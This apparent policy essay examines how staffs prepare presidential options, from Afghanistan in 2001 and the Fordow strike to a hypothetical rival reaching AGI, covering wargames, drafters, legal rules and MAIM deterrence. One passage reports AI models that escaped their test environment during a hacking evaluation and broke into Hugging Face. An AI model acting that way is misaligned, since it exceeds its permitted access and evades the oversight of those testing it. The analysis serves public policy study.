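After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush wanted to strike al-Qaeda and the Taliban government that sheltered it in Afghanistan, but the armed forces had no plan for a campaign there. Steinberg recalled that in the late 1990s the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had not wanted to provide any options against al-Qaeda. *Staff Statement 6*, from the commission that investigated the attacks, quotes Walter Slocombe, a former under secretary of defense, as saying that it would have been extraordinary to give the military a leading role against terrorism abroad. The main exception was in August 1998, when Bill Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on Afghan training camps 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies.

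General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, brought three options to a meeting at Camp David on 15 and 16 September. The first was to use cruise missiles again, the second added bombers, and the third added ground troops. The third was closest to what Bush wanted but was the least developed.

The CIA had more to offer. The Washington Post's *At Camp David, Advise and Dissent* reports that its director, George Tenet, arrived with a detailed plan for a covert war in Afghanistan and a list of proposed operations in 80 countries. He had shown Bush a shorter version on the 13th. CIA officers already had contacts among the Taliban's Afghan enemies, and officials had been working for months on a $200 million programme to help them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Had Plan for Covert Afghan Options Before 9/11* (2002) reports that officials finished the proposal on 10 September and that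 it was awaiting Bush's approval. The White House released this account while defending itself against claims that it had ignored the threat, so it had reason to make the plan sound nearly ready. But the CIA's first team landed in northern Afghanistan on 26 September, which suggests much of the preparation was real.

Bush's campaign combined the two organizations' ideas. CIA officers and special forces would work with Afghan militias while American aircraft bombed the Taliban. The war began on 7 October, 26 days after the attacks, and special forces first entered Afghanistan on 19 October, according to the timeline in *War and Decision* (2008), the memoir of the Pentagon official Douglas Feith. Geography caused part of the delay. The United States had no bases beside Afghanistan and needed neighbouring governments' permission to station rescue crews close enough to help a pilot who was shot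 down.

Newspapers were already writing about a quagmire when the Taliban lost Kabul on 13 November. The campaign had succeeded faster than most people expected, but it then ran into problems its planners had not solved. Afghan leaders did not agree on an interim government until 5 December. That month Osama bin Laden escaped from the mountains at Tora Bora. The method that let Bush start the war without a large army had left him short of troops there, and the United States was relying mostly on Afghan militias to block the way out.

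### A strike prepared for years

By contrast, the United States had spent years preparing an option to strike Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant dug into a mountain near Qom. After American bombers hit the plant on 22 June 2025, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described how the option was developed. In 2009 an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies such targets, was shown photographs of the site. He and a colleague spent more than 15 years studying it, tracking the construction, the ventilation shafts and the equipment going in. They concluded that no bomb then in American service could destroy it, and worked with engineers on one that might, the 30,000-pound GBU-57, which test crews dropped many times.

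When Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, Donald Trump therefore had an option that no other leader had. Seven B-2 bombers flew for about 18 hours and dropped 14 of the bombs, 12 on Fordow. A staff might have written the flight plan in the nine days between the first Israeli attack and the American one, but nobody could have designed and tested the bomb in that time.

After so much study, the officers had worked out how to destroy a building, which was the task they were set, but their plan covered only part of the problem. Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and after the strike international inspectors could not say where it was. American estimates of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months' delay to about two years.

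The American war with Iran in 2026 raises a different planning question, about the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the world's oil leaves the Gulf. Iran had threatened for decades to close the strait, so the United States had enough warning to plan for reopening it. It may have had no such plan, it may have had one that was too slow, or its leaders may have decided not to use the plan they had. Determining which is true would require the planning papers and the advice the president received, and both remain secret.

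### How long the options took

| Option | Who wrote it | Time to a draft or plan | Time to action | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small nuclear first strike, 1961 | A White House aide | A few weeks for a sketch | Never became a plan | Missiles aimed at Europe, left for later attacks |
| Limited nuclear options, from 1969 | A Pentagon panel, then military planners | 5 years to a directive, more than 7 to small options | Never used | At first, any clear idea of how small or for what purpose |
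| Instant Thunder, 1990 | Air Force headquarters staff | 9 days | 162 days, as part of a much larger plan | The Iraqi army in Kuwait |
| Covert war in Afghanistan, 2001 | The CIA | Largely written before the attacks | 15 days to the first team | A government to replace the Taliban |
| Air strikes and special forces in Afghanistan, 2001 | Central Command, building on the CIA's plan | Under 4 weeks | 26 days to the first strikes, 38 to special forces | Enough troops to seal the border |
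| Fordow, 2025 | A defence agency and the Air Force | Some 15 years of study | About 18 hours' flight | The enriched uranium |

The figures are not strictly comparable because they are counted from different kinds of events. The count for Instant Thunder starts with Schwarzkopf's telephone call, the one for Afghanistan with the attacks, and the one for the limited nuclear options with a briefing that frightened a new president. The 162 days before the Gulf War also include months of diplomacy and a decision to send far more troops, so they are a poor measure of how soon the aircraft could have attacked.

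Still, writing the plan was seldom the slowest step. A few dozen officers with a theory and a list of targets produced a campaign in nine days. Nobody could hurry the work of developing a new bomb, securing a base in another country or building a command centre able to survive a nuclear attack. The limited nuclear options were the exception. The missiles and bombers already existed, but the planning took years because the staff did not believe in the task and no crisis forced anyone to finish it.

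These cases are famous and all come from the United States, which has the largest range of forces and some of the most accessible archives. Nobody has drawn a random sample of leaders' requests, which would be hard because a prime minister who drops an idea after hearing it would take a month may leave no record. A staff wrote a new campaign, Instant Thunder, in nine days, but that doesn't prove that staffs can usually work so fast.

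Being outsiders both helped and hurt Kaysen and Warden. They were free to ignore the plan that the responsible staff was defending. Warden's draft survived because the commander who would fight the war had asked for it, while Kaysen's reached the Joint Chiefs as a criticism of their work from an economist they barely knew. Each man also left out what he thought mattered least, which for Warden was the Iraqi army in Kuwait. The later plan targeted that army after Schwarzkopf, Powell and Horner had all raised it with him.

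## What could be offered to a president if a rival reached AGI first

A staff planning against a rival's artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have no list of targets to start from, and its members might not even agree that the rival had reached AGI. By contrast, Kaysen could count Soviet bomber bases, and Warden could look up Iraqi targets on a computer list.

No government has published a plan for a rival reaching AGI first, but one may exist. Governments keep most war plans secret, and they would be especially careful with one that relied on spies or on hidden access to a rival's computers. American officials have at least discussed advanced AI in private. The Washington Times (2025) reports that before a public Senate hearing in March 2025, lawmakers met privately with US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's AI office and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental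 military technology.

Most of the public work comes from research institutes, especially RAND, which has advised the US military since the 1940s. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on how competition between the United States and China might affect stability. CIGI, a Canadian institute, ran a day-long exercise in spring 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister. Its *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the exercise and urges governments to assess the hardest scenarios immediately. None of this work amounts to a plan, and researchers at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI are still asking "what needs to be planned for now".

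### Knowing that it has happened

RAND researchers Mitre and Predd define AGI in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks", but describe the threshold as "unknown, potentially unknowable". People who accept this definition can still disagree about which humans the system must match, on which tasks, and how much it may cost to run. Suppose a Chinese system matches an average office worker in March and the best specialists in September, and by the following June is cheap enough for China to run a million copies. An official could reasonably say AGI arrived in any of those months, so two officials with the same plan might start it more than a year apart. Some people already call the best current systems AGI, while Sytsma's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) still calls AGI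 hypothetical.

A nuclear test is much easier to recognize than the arrival of AGI. In September 1949 an American weather plane collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic explosion, and President Truman announced the discovery later that month. Training an AI model produces a large computer file, which the company can test in private. Even its own engineers may need weeks to find out what the model can do.

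A planner would therefore have to choose some other sign that the moment had come.

| Possible trigger for a plan | What an intelligence agency would need | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The rival announces that it has AGI | A newspaper | The announcement may be a bluff or an appeal for money |
| The rival's system passes an agreed set of tests | A copy of the system, or access to it | The rival can keep its best system private |
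| The rival builds a certain amount of computing power | Satellite photographs and trade records | Large data centres show effort, not results |
| The rival does something no human team could do | Evidence of the act and of who ordered it | The rival has already begun to use its advantage |

The second trigger works for models that a company has released. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but only because DeepSeek had put them online for anyone to download. The fourth trigger is the most convincing and leaves the least time.

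A president's options also depend on knowing whether anybody ordered an attack. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. To complete a test of their hacking ability, the company's models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. If a Chinese model did the same to an American company, officials in Washington might well assume that Beijing was responsible. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made similar assumptions in 1962.

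### A false report about a Chinese ship

A president would probably learn of a rival's success from an intelligence report. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed that the report had wrongly claimed the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

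*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

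The forces then acted as they had trained to, launching aircraft and preparing an armed team to board. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to start because they had re-examined the intelligence and found that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". This may be an exaggeration, since China might only have protested. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

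In the earlier example of the minelayers, ministers could not order a boarding because the navy had no trained team. Here the team and the aircraft were ready, which made it easy to act on a mistake. The standard format made things worse. Officers are used to trusting it because it normally means an analyst has weighed the evidence, but in this case a chatbot had supplied both the conclusion and the layout.

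People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found none. But a chatbot lets one analyst produce a finished-looking report very quickly. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* cites CNN's sources as saying that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching them when choosing targets. Without a common rule, the next check may depend on who is on duty, which routines are supposed to prevent.

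A report that a Chinese laboratory had reached AGI would be harder to disprove than the claim about the cargo, which somebody could have settled by opening the hold. To check the report, officials would need either the AI system itself or a source inside the laboratory, and they might have to decide before they had either.

### How long there would be to act

The time a president has depends mainly on whether an early lead in AGI lasts. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary advantages from self-reinforcing ones. A self-reinforcing advantage could arise if a country used its AI to speed up its AI research.

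A rough calculation with invented numbers indicates how much the rival's lead depends on the two countries' relative speed. Suppose the rival is 6 months ahead and advances *k* times as fast as the country behind it. After *t* months its lead, measured at the follower's pace, is 6 + (*k* − 1)*t* months. If both move at the same speed, *k* is 1 and the lead stays at 6 months. If AI doubles the rival's speed, *k* is 2, and the lead grows to 12 months after 6 months and 18 months after a year. But followers can often learn from a leader's published work and products. If that lets the follower move twice as fast as the leader, *k* is 0.5 and the lead is gone in a year.

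In the last case the president can wait, and an attack would risk a war over an advantage that was about to disappear. With *k* at 2, each month of delay makes the position worse, and the best time to act may have passed before anyone noticed. Neither the president nor the advisers would know *k*, and the officials most alarmed about the rival would probably give the highest estimates, much as Joffre told the French cabinet how much territory France would lose for each day of delay.

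Software is also easy to copy. If a rival kept copies of its model at five known sites, and an attack had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Even then, a single unknown copy would survive. Taylor had the same problem with the "known" missiles in Cuba, though a missile is much harder to hide than a disk. An attack on the data centres could still slow the rival down, since the model is of little use without powerful computers to run it, but it would not put the rival back where it had been before.

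### What RAND's players did

RAND has explored this question through its "Day After AGI" games, in which players act as senior officials who must advise the president during a crisis. After the first year, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That averages about 13 players per session and fewer than six sessions per scenario. RAND has now run hundreds of sessions.

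*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to an AGI race. The players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announced that it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI, and asked the government for direct support. A player acting as the national security adviser led the discussion of courses of action that, in the scenario, the players' staffs had prepared.

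Much of the argument was about whether China could keep to its timetable and whether the American company's claim was true. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such questions quickly. They also disagreed about what China would gain by being first. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Others thought the technology itself was the greater danger and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

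Players' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive measures, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its normal procedures. That bypass deserves more attention than any particular recommendation, because civilians use these procedures to ask whether a plan's assumptions are reasonable and what alternatives the staff rejected. A president who believes the rival's lead is permanent is likely to skip those questions just when the assumption behind the operation is least certain.

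The players suggested helping American companies through measures such as investment, looser energy regulation and access to secret government data. The government could share data fairly quickly, but new power stations take years to build, so much of this would have helped only if it had begun well before the crisis.

In "Two Moonshots", China is trying to reach AGI but has not yet succeeded. "Cyber Surprise", another scenario in the series, comes closer to a rival that has succeeded, because in it a Chinese system outclasses American cyber defences. This is a harder problem for the staff, because a rival that can get into American networks at will may be able to read the options before the president does, and retaliating in kind means fighting where the United States is weakest. American officials would be poorly prepared even without AGI. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding,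 Dickson and Pusztaszeri found that American policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict when the Center for Strategic and International Studies presented them with a hypothetical deadly cyberattack.

Players in other games also noticed the lack of preparation. In the four sessions described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players wished that the government had written a detailed response plan before the crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found, in exercises with German, Dutch and French officials, that international negotiations moved too slowly to help and that governments knew only what the AI developer chose to tell them.

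The games help show what people think they lack, but they are poor evidence of what a real president would be offered. RAND's designers wrote the courses of action in "Two Moonshots". In a real crisis, departments with their own habits and interests would write them, and nobody could order an operation just by describing it. A player who recommends disabling a Chinese data centre does not find out whether Cyber Command could do it, or how long it would take. A two-hour discussion among a dozen people also does not reproduce the fatigue and fear of the second week of the Cuban missile crisis. Six sessions are too few to show how often officials would choose one course over another, particularly as RAND did not pick the players at random.

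Girven fairly describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", but others may treat the games as forecasts. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies that rehearse for the day after a huge cyberattack. He argues that journalists treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. A hundred groups of players responding to an imaginary Chinese breakthrough would not show how likely a real one is.

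### The options each department already has

If Allison was right that leaders can order only what organizations already know how to do, each department would offer the president an adapted version of its usual work. The contents of any American plans are secret, so the following is a prediction based on each organization's purpose.

| Option | Who would offer it | What they prepared it for | Where it might fall short |
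|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation | Cyber Command and the National Security Agency | Spying on foreign networks and disrupting them | The rival can restore copies, and its AI may be better at defence |
| Military strike | The combatant command for the Pacific | A war with China, most likely over Taiwan | It would mean attacking a nuclear power, and copies could survive |
| Espionage | The CIA and the National Security Agency | Stealing secrets and giving warning | It may take years to recruit a source or gain access |
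| Export controls | The Department of Commerce | Keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands | A rival that has AGI already has the chips it needed to build it |
| Diplomacy | The State Department and the White House | Summits, protests and arms control | The two sides have no agreed definition to write into a treaty |

The slower options on this list are also less dangerous. Export controls have most of their effect over years, and negotiators could spend months deciding what to count. A president who believed he had two weeks would be left with little except cyber operations and force, like the ministers whose only remaining choice was to bomb the minelayers' port. An exaggerated report of the rival's speed could therefore limit the president's options as much as a missing plan would.

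A strike on Chinese data centres would be a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from growing stronger when it is not about to attack. Moltke used this reasoning in spring 1914, when he wanted to fight Russia before it finished rearming. The Chinese leadership would not know that the Americans intended to stop at data centres, and might assume that its nuclear forces were next.

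It would be easy to overlook needs that no department is responsible for. The president would first need a team able to judge whether the report of a rival's AGI was true, with access to intelligence and enough technical skill to question it. He might want inspectors who could verify a Chinese promise to slow down, and a tested way for the government to work with American AI companies in an emergency. He would also need help protecting hospitals, banks and power companies, which mostly run their own computers and are outside military command. Some of this work may be under way in secret, but it crosses departmental boundaries, and such work has usually gone unrehearsed in the past.

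Another possibility is to do nothing drastic and prepare to live with the result. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes a version in which the United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its later choices open. Staffs seldom present waiting as a worked-out option with its own tasks and timetable, so it can look like a failure to decide when set beside four or five detailed operations.

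### What the president wants and what the drafters include

Krasner would expect the options to depend more on the president's aims than on any department's habits. "Two Moonshots" gives this view some support. Its players all had the same scenario and staff papers, but they recommended different things depending on whether they feared China or the technology more. A president with strong views on that question would presumably make them known, and the departments would bring him options to match.

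On Krasner's account, an option can be missing because of policy. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump and some of his allies opposed drastically curbing AI development. Officials who know this have little reason to work for a year on how the United States and China could slow down together. If a president suddenly wanted such a plan, the staff would have nothing ready, but blaming bureaucratic routine would be misleading because he or his predecessor could have asked for one. Krasner's argument is less helpful for judging what a president could do about the missing plan in the two weeks after a report that a rival had reached AGI.

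The people who draft the options would have unusual influence, because so few senior officials could check their work. Obama's staff could ask where the figure of 400,000 Afghan soldiers and police came from and understand the answer, but a president told that a Chinese model has a 70 percent chance of defeating American network defences would have trouble knowing what to ask. The Pentagon, which has far more planners than other departments, might offer small, medium and large versions of one cyber operation, with a diplomatic protest at one end and a strike at the other. The president would appear to have five options, but the list could easily leave out everything the planners had not been trained to think about.

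AI companies would be a second group of experts whom the president could not easily check, and they would have a great deal at stake. In "Two Moonshots" the American company that announces a breakthrough also asks for public support. Its engineers might believe that China is about to overtake them, but they would benefit if the president believed it too. Shamir and colleagues found in Europe that officials who depend on a developer for information learn what the developer decides to share. The military planners working for McChrystal at least answered to the president, while a company's executives answer to its shareholders.

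Suppose a president asks for joint inspections of American and Chinese data centres, and the staff has no plan to offer. Allison would say that no agency has trained inspectors. Krasner would say that no earlier president cared enough to have any trained. A third possibility is that officers like those who blocked Cartwright's option for a smaller force in 2009 might have had a draft plan but thought it too naive to show the president. In all three cases the president would have no plan to use that week, and a historian would need the staff papers to tell which explanation was right.

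### The government that falls behind may be China's

At the end of 2026 the United States is ahead in AI, so Chinese leaders may be the ones who need options. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. But outsiders can compare only the models that companies let them test, so neither government can be sure how capable the other country's unreleased models are.

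A lead of a few months is short compared with the time it takes to build a data centre or negotiate a treaty. It could vanish after one good idea or one theft, or grow if AI speeds up American research more than Chinese research. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* therefore considers how either country might gain or lose power. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping presented China as the leader of a new global AI order. CSIS reads the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race, which seems much stronger than the remarks it reports.

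Chinese intelligence officers would have the same trouble as American ones deciding whether a rival had reached AGI. An American company that told investors it had reached AGI might be boasting, but if it then asked Washington for support, as in RAND's game, Beijing could reasonably take the request as confirmation. RAND's players saw that moment only from the American side.

Little is public about how Chinese staffs would prepare options for Xi, but they would find it hard to ignore their plans for a war over Taiwan, which the armed forces have spent decades preparing for. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, including those in American data centres. If Xi asked for a way to slow American AI development, his officers might offer a blockade of the island, which they had planned for a different reason.

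## Who would write the options, and whether to write them in advance

An American president who wanted to slow Chinese AI could ask a regional military headquarters, a spy agency, a trade department or an AI company for options. The choice of source would affect what the options contained and who checked them.

### The possible drafters

Indo-Pacific Command, the regional headquarters responsible for China, would probably start from its plans for a war over Taiwan. An article in Defense One (2026) describes how a command usually answers a commander's request for targeting options. Intelligence officers build a database of possible targets and a list of buildings that nobody may strike. Specialists match targets to the available munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences. The strategy and plans staff then turns the database into a war plan. This process would probably produce a list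 of data centres and power stations, because no step in it considers an inspection agreement.

Cyber Command would offer to corrupt a training run or shut down a data centre's cooling. Congress told the head of Cyber Command to establish processes for planning in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But its officers might have a reason not to offer an attack, because the National Security Agency could be using the same hidden access to watch the laboratory, and an attack usually reveals it. The same officer has usually headed both organizations, and might choose between attacking and watching before the president heard of the option.

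The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to fit the commands' ideas together. Although it commands no forces, it knows what else they may be needed for. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war with Iran exposed the need for a better way to plan operations using a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. So the Joint Staff might point out that a strike on data centres would use up missiles meant for defending Taiwan. Civilians under the under secretary for policy would be more likely to ask what Japan would allow from its bases, and how Beijing could tell a limited strike from the start of a larger war.

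The CIA would probably offer to steal secrets or to carry out sabotage that nobody could trace. The sabotage would be a covert action, which section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines as an operation to influence conditions abroad without the American role becoming apparent. The president normally has to approve a covert action first, in a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Stealing secrets counts as ordinary intelligence work and needs no finding. Since 2018 the law has also treated most secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, so a president could order much the same sabotage through Cyber Command without a finding.

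| Operation | Who would run it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of a laboratory | CIA | A written presidential finding, and notice to the intelligence committees or, in extraordinary cases, to eight members of Congress |
| Secret disruption of its network | Cyber Command | Notice to the defence committees within 48 hours afterwards, if the operation counts as sensitive |
| Air strike on a data centre | Indo-Pacific Command | A report to Congress within 48 hours; lawyers dispute whether Congress must approve first |
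| Ban on selling it chips or software | Commerce | A published rule or listing |
| Freezing its dollar assets | Treasury | A declared national emergency, and reports to Congress |

A White House in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer a military cyber operation, whether or not it would work.

The Treasury can move quickly. The United States and its allies froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves within four days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, though officials had spent months preparing sanctions. Freezing a Chinese laboratory's assets would hurt the company but would not affect any model it had already trained. Planners could easily leave out the Department of Commerce, which controls chip exports. Donald Trump addressed his June 2026 directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to 15 officials,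 including the Treasury secretary but not the commerce secretary. Trump told the intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI, but the public text contains no order for a plan against a rival's AGI. He also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which might contain one.

White House staff could combine a chip ban, a warning to Beijing and a cyber operation in a single options paper. CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan* describes departments turning to the National Security Council "out of desperation" to coordinate their work. White House aides know better than anyone what the president wants, but like Kaysen in 1961, they have no forces of their own and would have to guess what the military commands could do.

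AI companies know the most about judging another laboratory's claims. In the June directive, Trump also called for a reserve of AI experts from outside government, and many of the best-qualified people probably work for these companies or own shares in them. The companies would profit from a strike on a Chinese competitor. They would also have reason to dislike joint inspections or an agreed slowdown, because these would apply to their own data centres.

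Companies can also limit how the government uses their models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts a dispute over the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting, whose language tools ran on Anthropic's model Claude. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court. In a June directive, Trump told agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system the military depends on.

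### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

Congress has given one committee a related task. Section 1535 of the 2026 defense authorization act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are to lead it. The committee must assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and develop "options and counter-artificial intelligence strategies" to defend against adversaries' use of advanced AI. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The committee ends in December 2027.

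Defending against a rival's use of AGI is a narrower task than stopping the rival from getting it, so members who read the law strictly might never discuss a strike. The law names mostly the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of buying, research, intelligence and money. It leaves out the under secretary for policy, who drafts the guidance for contingency plans, and all the combatant commanders, whose staffs write the plans. The Secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department, but the law gives no seat to the State Department, Commerce or the CIA. Lawfare points out that Congress also left AGI undefined.

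Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met. This proves little, because the Pentagon did not have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. A bigger worry is that Congress provided no staff or budget, and members with full-time jobs may hand the work to subordinates. If the committee meets once a quarter, as the law requires, it may have only three or four meetings before the report is due.

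Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing in a letter that his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He suggested that the committee study whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre, and whether AI that speeds up its own development could give one country a lasting lead. The answers would help a president decide whether he needed to act, but Banks did not ask what actions the president could order.

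A body drawn from several departments could cover more than a single department could. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which draws on a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and company staff, finds that the government has no robust contingency plans for advanced AI. One of its suggestions is a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to bring intelligence and planning together. The hub would still depend on the departments for people and information, and they might be slow to provide either.

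### Drafting with AI

Military planners already use AI to help write plans. In March 2025 the Pentagon chose Scale AI to supply planning and wargaming software called Thunderforge, first to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command (DefenseScoop, *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, 2025). All the combatant commands now use Maven Smart System, whose functions include planning. By June 2026, commands were producing war plans "faster and sooner" with AI, according to DefenseScoop (2026). An experimental Army program called COA-GPT is meant to cut some planning from hours or days to seconds (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*).

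The Washington Times (2026) quotes a report's complaint that staffs need two years to write an operational plan, which is often out of date before it is printed. Faster drafting would help most when a president changes the goal during planning. In 2009 McChrystal's troop request was still based on defeating the Taliban after Obama had begun to move away from that aim, and better software might have let the staff redo the figures in a day. Faster drafting would not shorten the time needed to train a boarding party or get permission to use a base, and such tasks took most of the time in many earlier crises.

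Checking the drafts also takes time. Suppose a program writes 20 courses of action in a minute and an officer needs half a day to check each one. One officer would need ten days, so a staff with a two-day deadline would need five officers or would have to send the president courses that nobody had checked. Three drafts from the same model may also well share a mistake, whereas three human teams may each make a different one. Researchers at the National Defense University's INSS argue that AI systems increasingly determine how commanders see their options. If so, some of the influence that Mullen had when he held back Cartwright's plan could pass to whoever configures the software, perhaps without their knowing it.

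The Pentagon has few people to watch for this. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that oversees whether the military uses AI responsibly had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

### The case for planning now

In an August 2026 CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise in which officials would work out at what point, and how, they might try to keep China from reaching AGI. He also recommends preparing to "reverse engineer or steal" the technology if China gets it first. He wants officials to consider options from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his suggestion that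 cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes proposes that agencies study these measures, and he also recommends talks with China and better ways of tracking progress toward AGI.

An exercise could show officials which capabilities they lack while they still have time to build them. Stokes has said, for example, that American intelligence has not for decades been organized to gather technological secrets. If so, a president who counted on stealing a Chinese model would be in the same position as Sazonov in July 1914, who based his diplomacy on a partial mobilization the army had not planned.

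Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that the US government should plan for an AI crisis whether or not it expects rapid progress. They note that the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and the Russian invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's strategy, although officials could have foreseen many of the trends behind them. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise concludes that a government must develop its tools and plans long before it needs them. Someone who accepts these arguments for preparing could still oppose preparing an attack.

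*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that the rival would know about, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any country that tried to dominate others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, which could include anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper compares this with nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because it expects ruin in return.

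Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning the race at 10 and would lose 5 if others sabotaged its project. If the chance of successful sabotage is *s*, its expected payoff from racing is 10(1 − *s*) − 5*s*, which is positive as long as *s* is below two-thirds. To deter this government, its rivals must convince it that they would probably attempt sabotage and would usually succeed.

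Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of the three repeats the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They add that neither country is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that moved fast enough might finish before anyone could stop it, and could then prevent the attack.

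A defender of MAIM could answer that sabotage does not have to destroy everything, because ruining one long training run might delay the rival by months. But a smaller loss deters less. If the government in the example would lose only 1 instead of 5 from sabotage, it goes ahead unless the sabotage has more than a 91 percent chance of success.

Wang headed Scale AI when the paper appeared, and the company received the Thunderforge contract that same month. His argument may still be right, but a president who wanted independent advice on such a plan could easily end up consulting someone who sells the software for writing it.

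### Objections to having an attack ready

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, responded to Stokes's proposals with a warning that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He said that attacking them because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes accepts that planners must consider the risk of a general war, and could reply that they will assess that risk better in an exercise than in a crisis. This does not fully answer Hartung, because officials who have rehearsed an attack several times may find it easier to recommend.

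Critics can also argue that a finished attack plan tends to become the default. The evidence is mixed. Trump used the Fordow option nine days after Israel began bombing Iran, but in October 1962 Kennedy chose a blockade even though he had a rehearsed air plan. One important difference is that the Navy could prepare the blockade within a week. If an attack is the only option ready, as it was for the ministers facing the minelayers, the critics' fear is much more reasonable.

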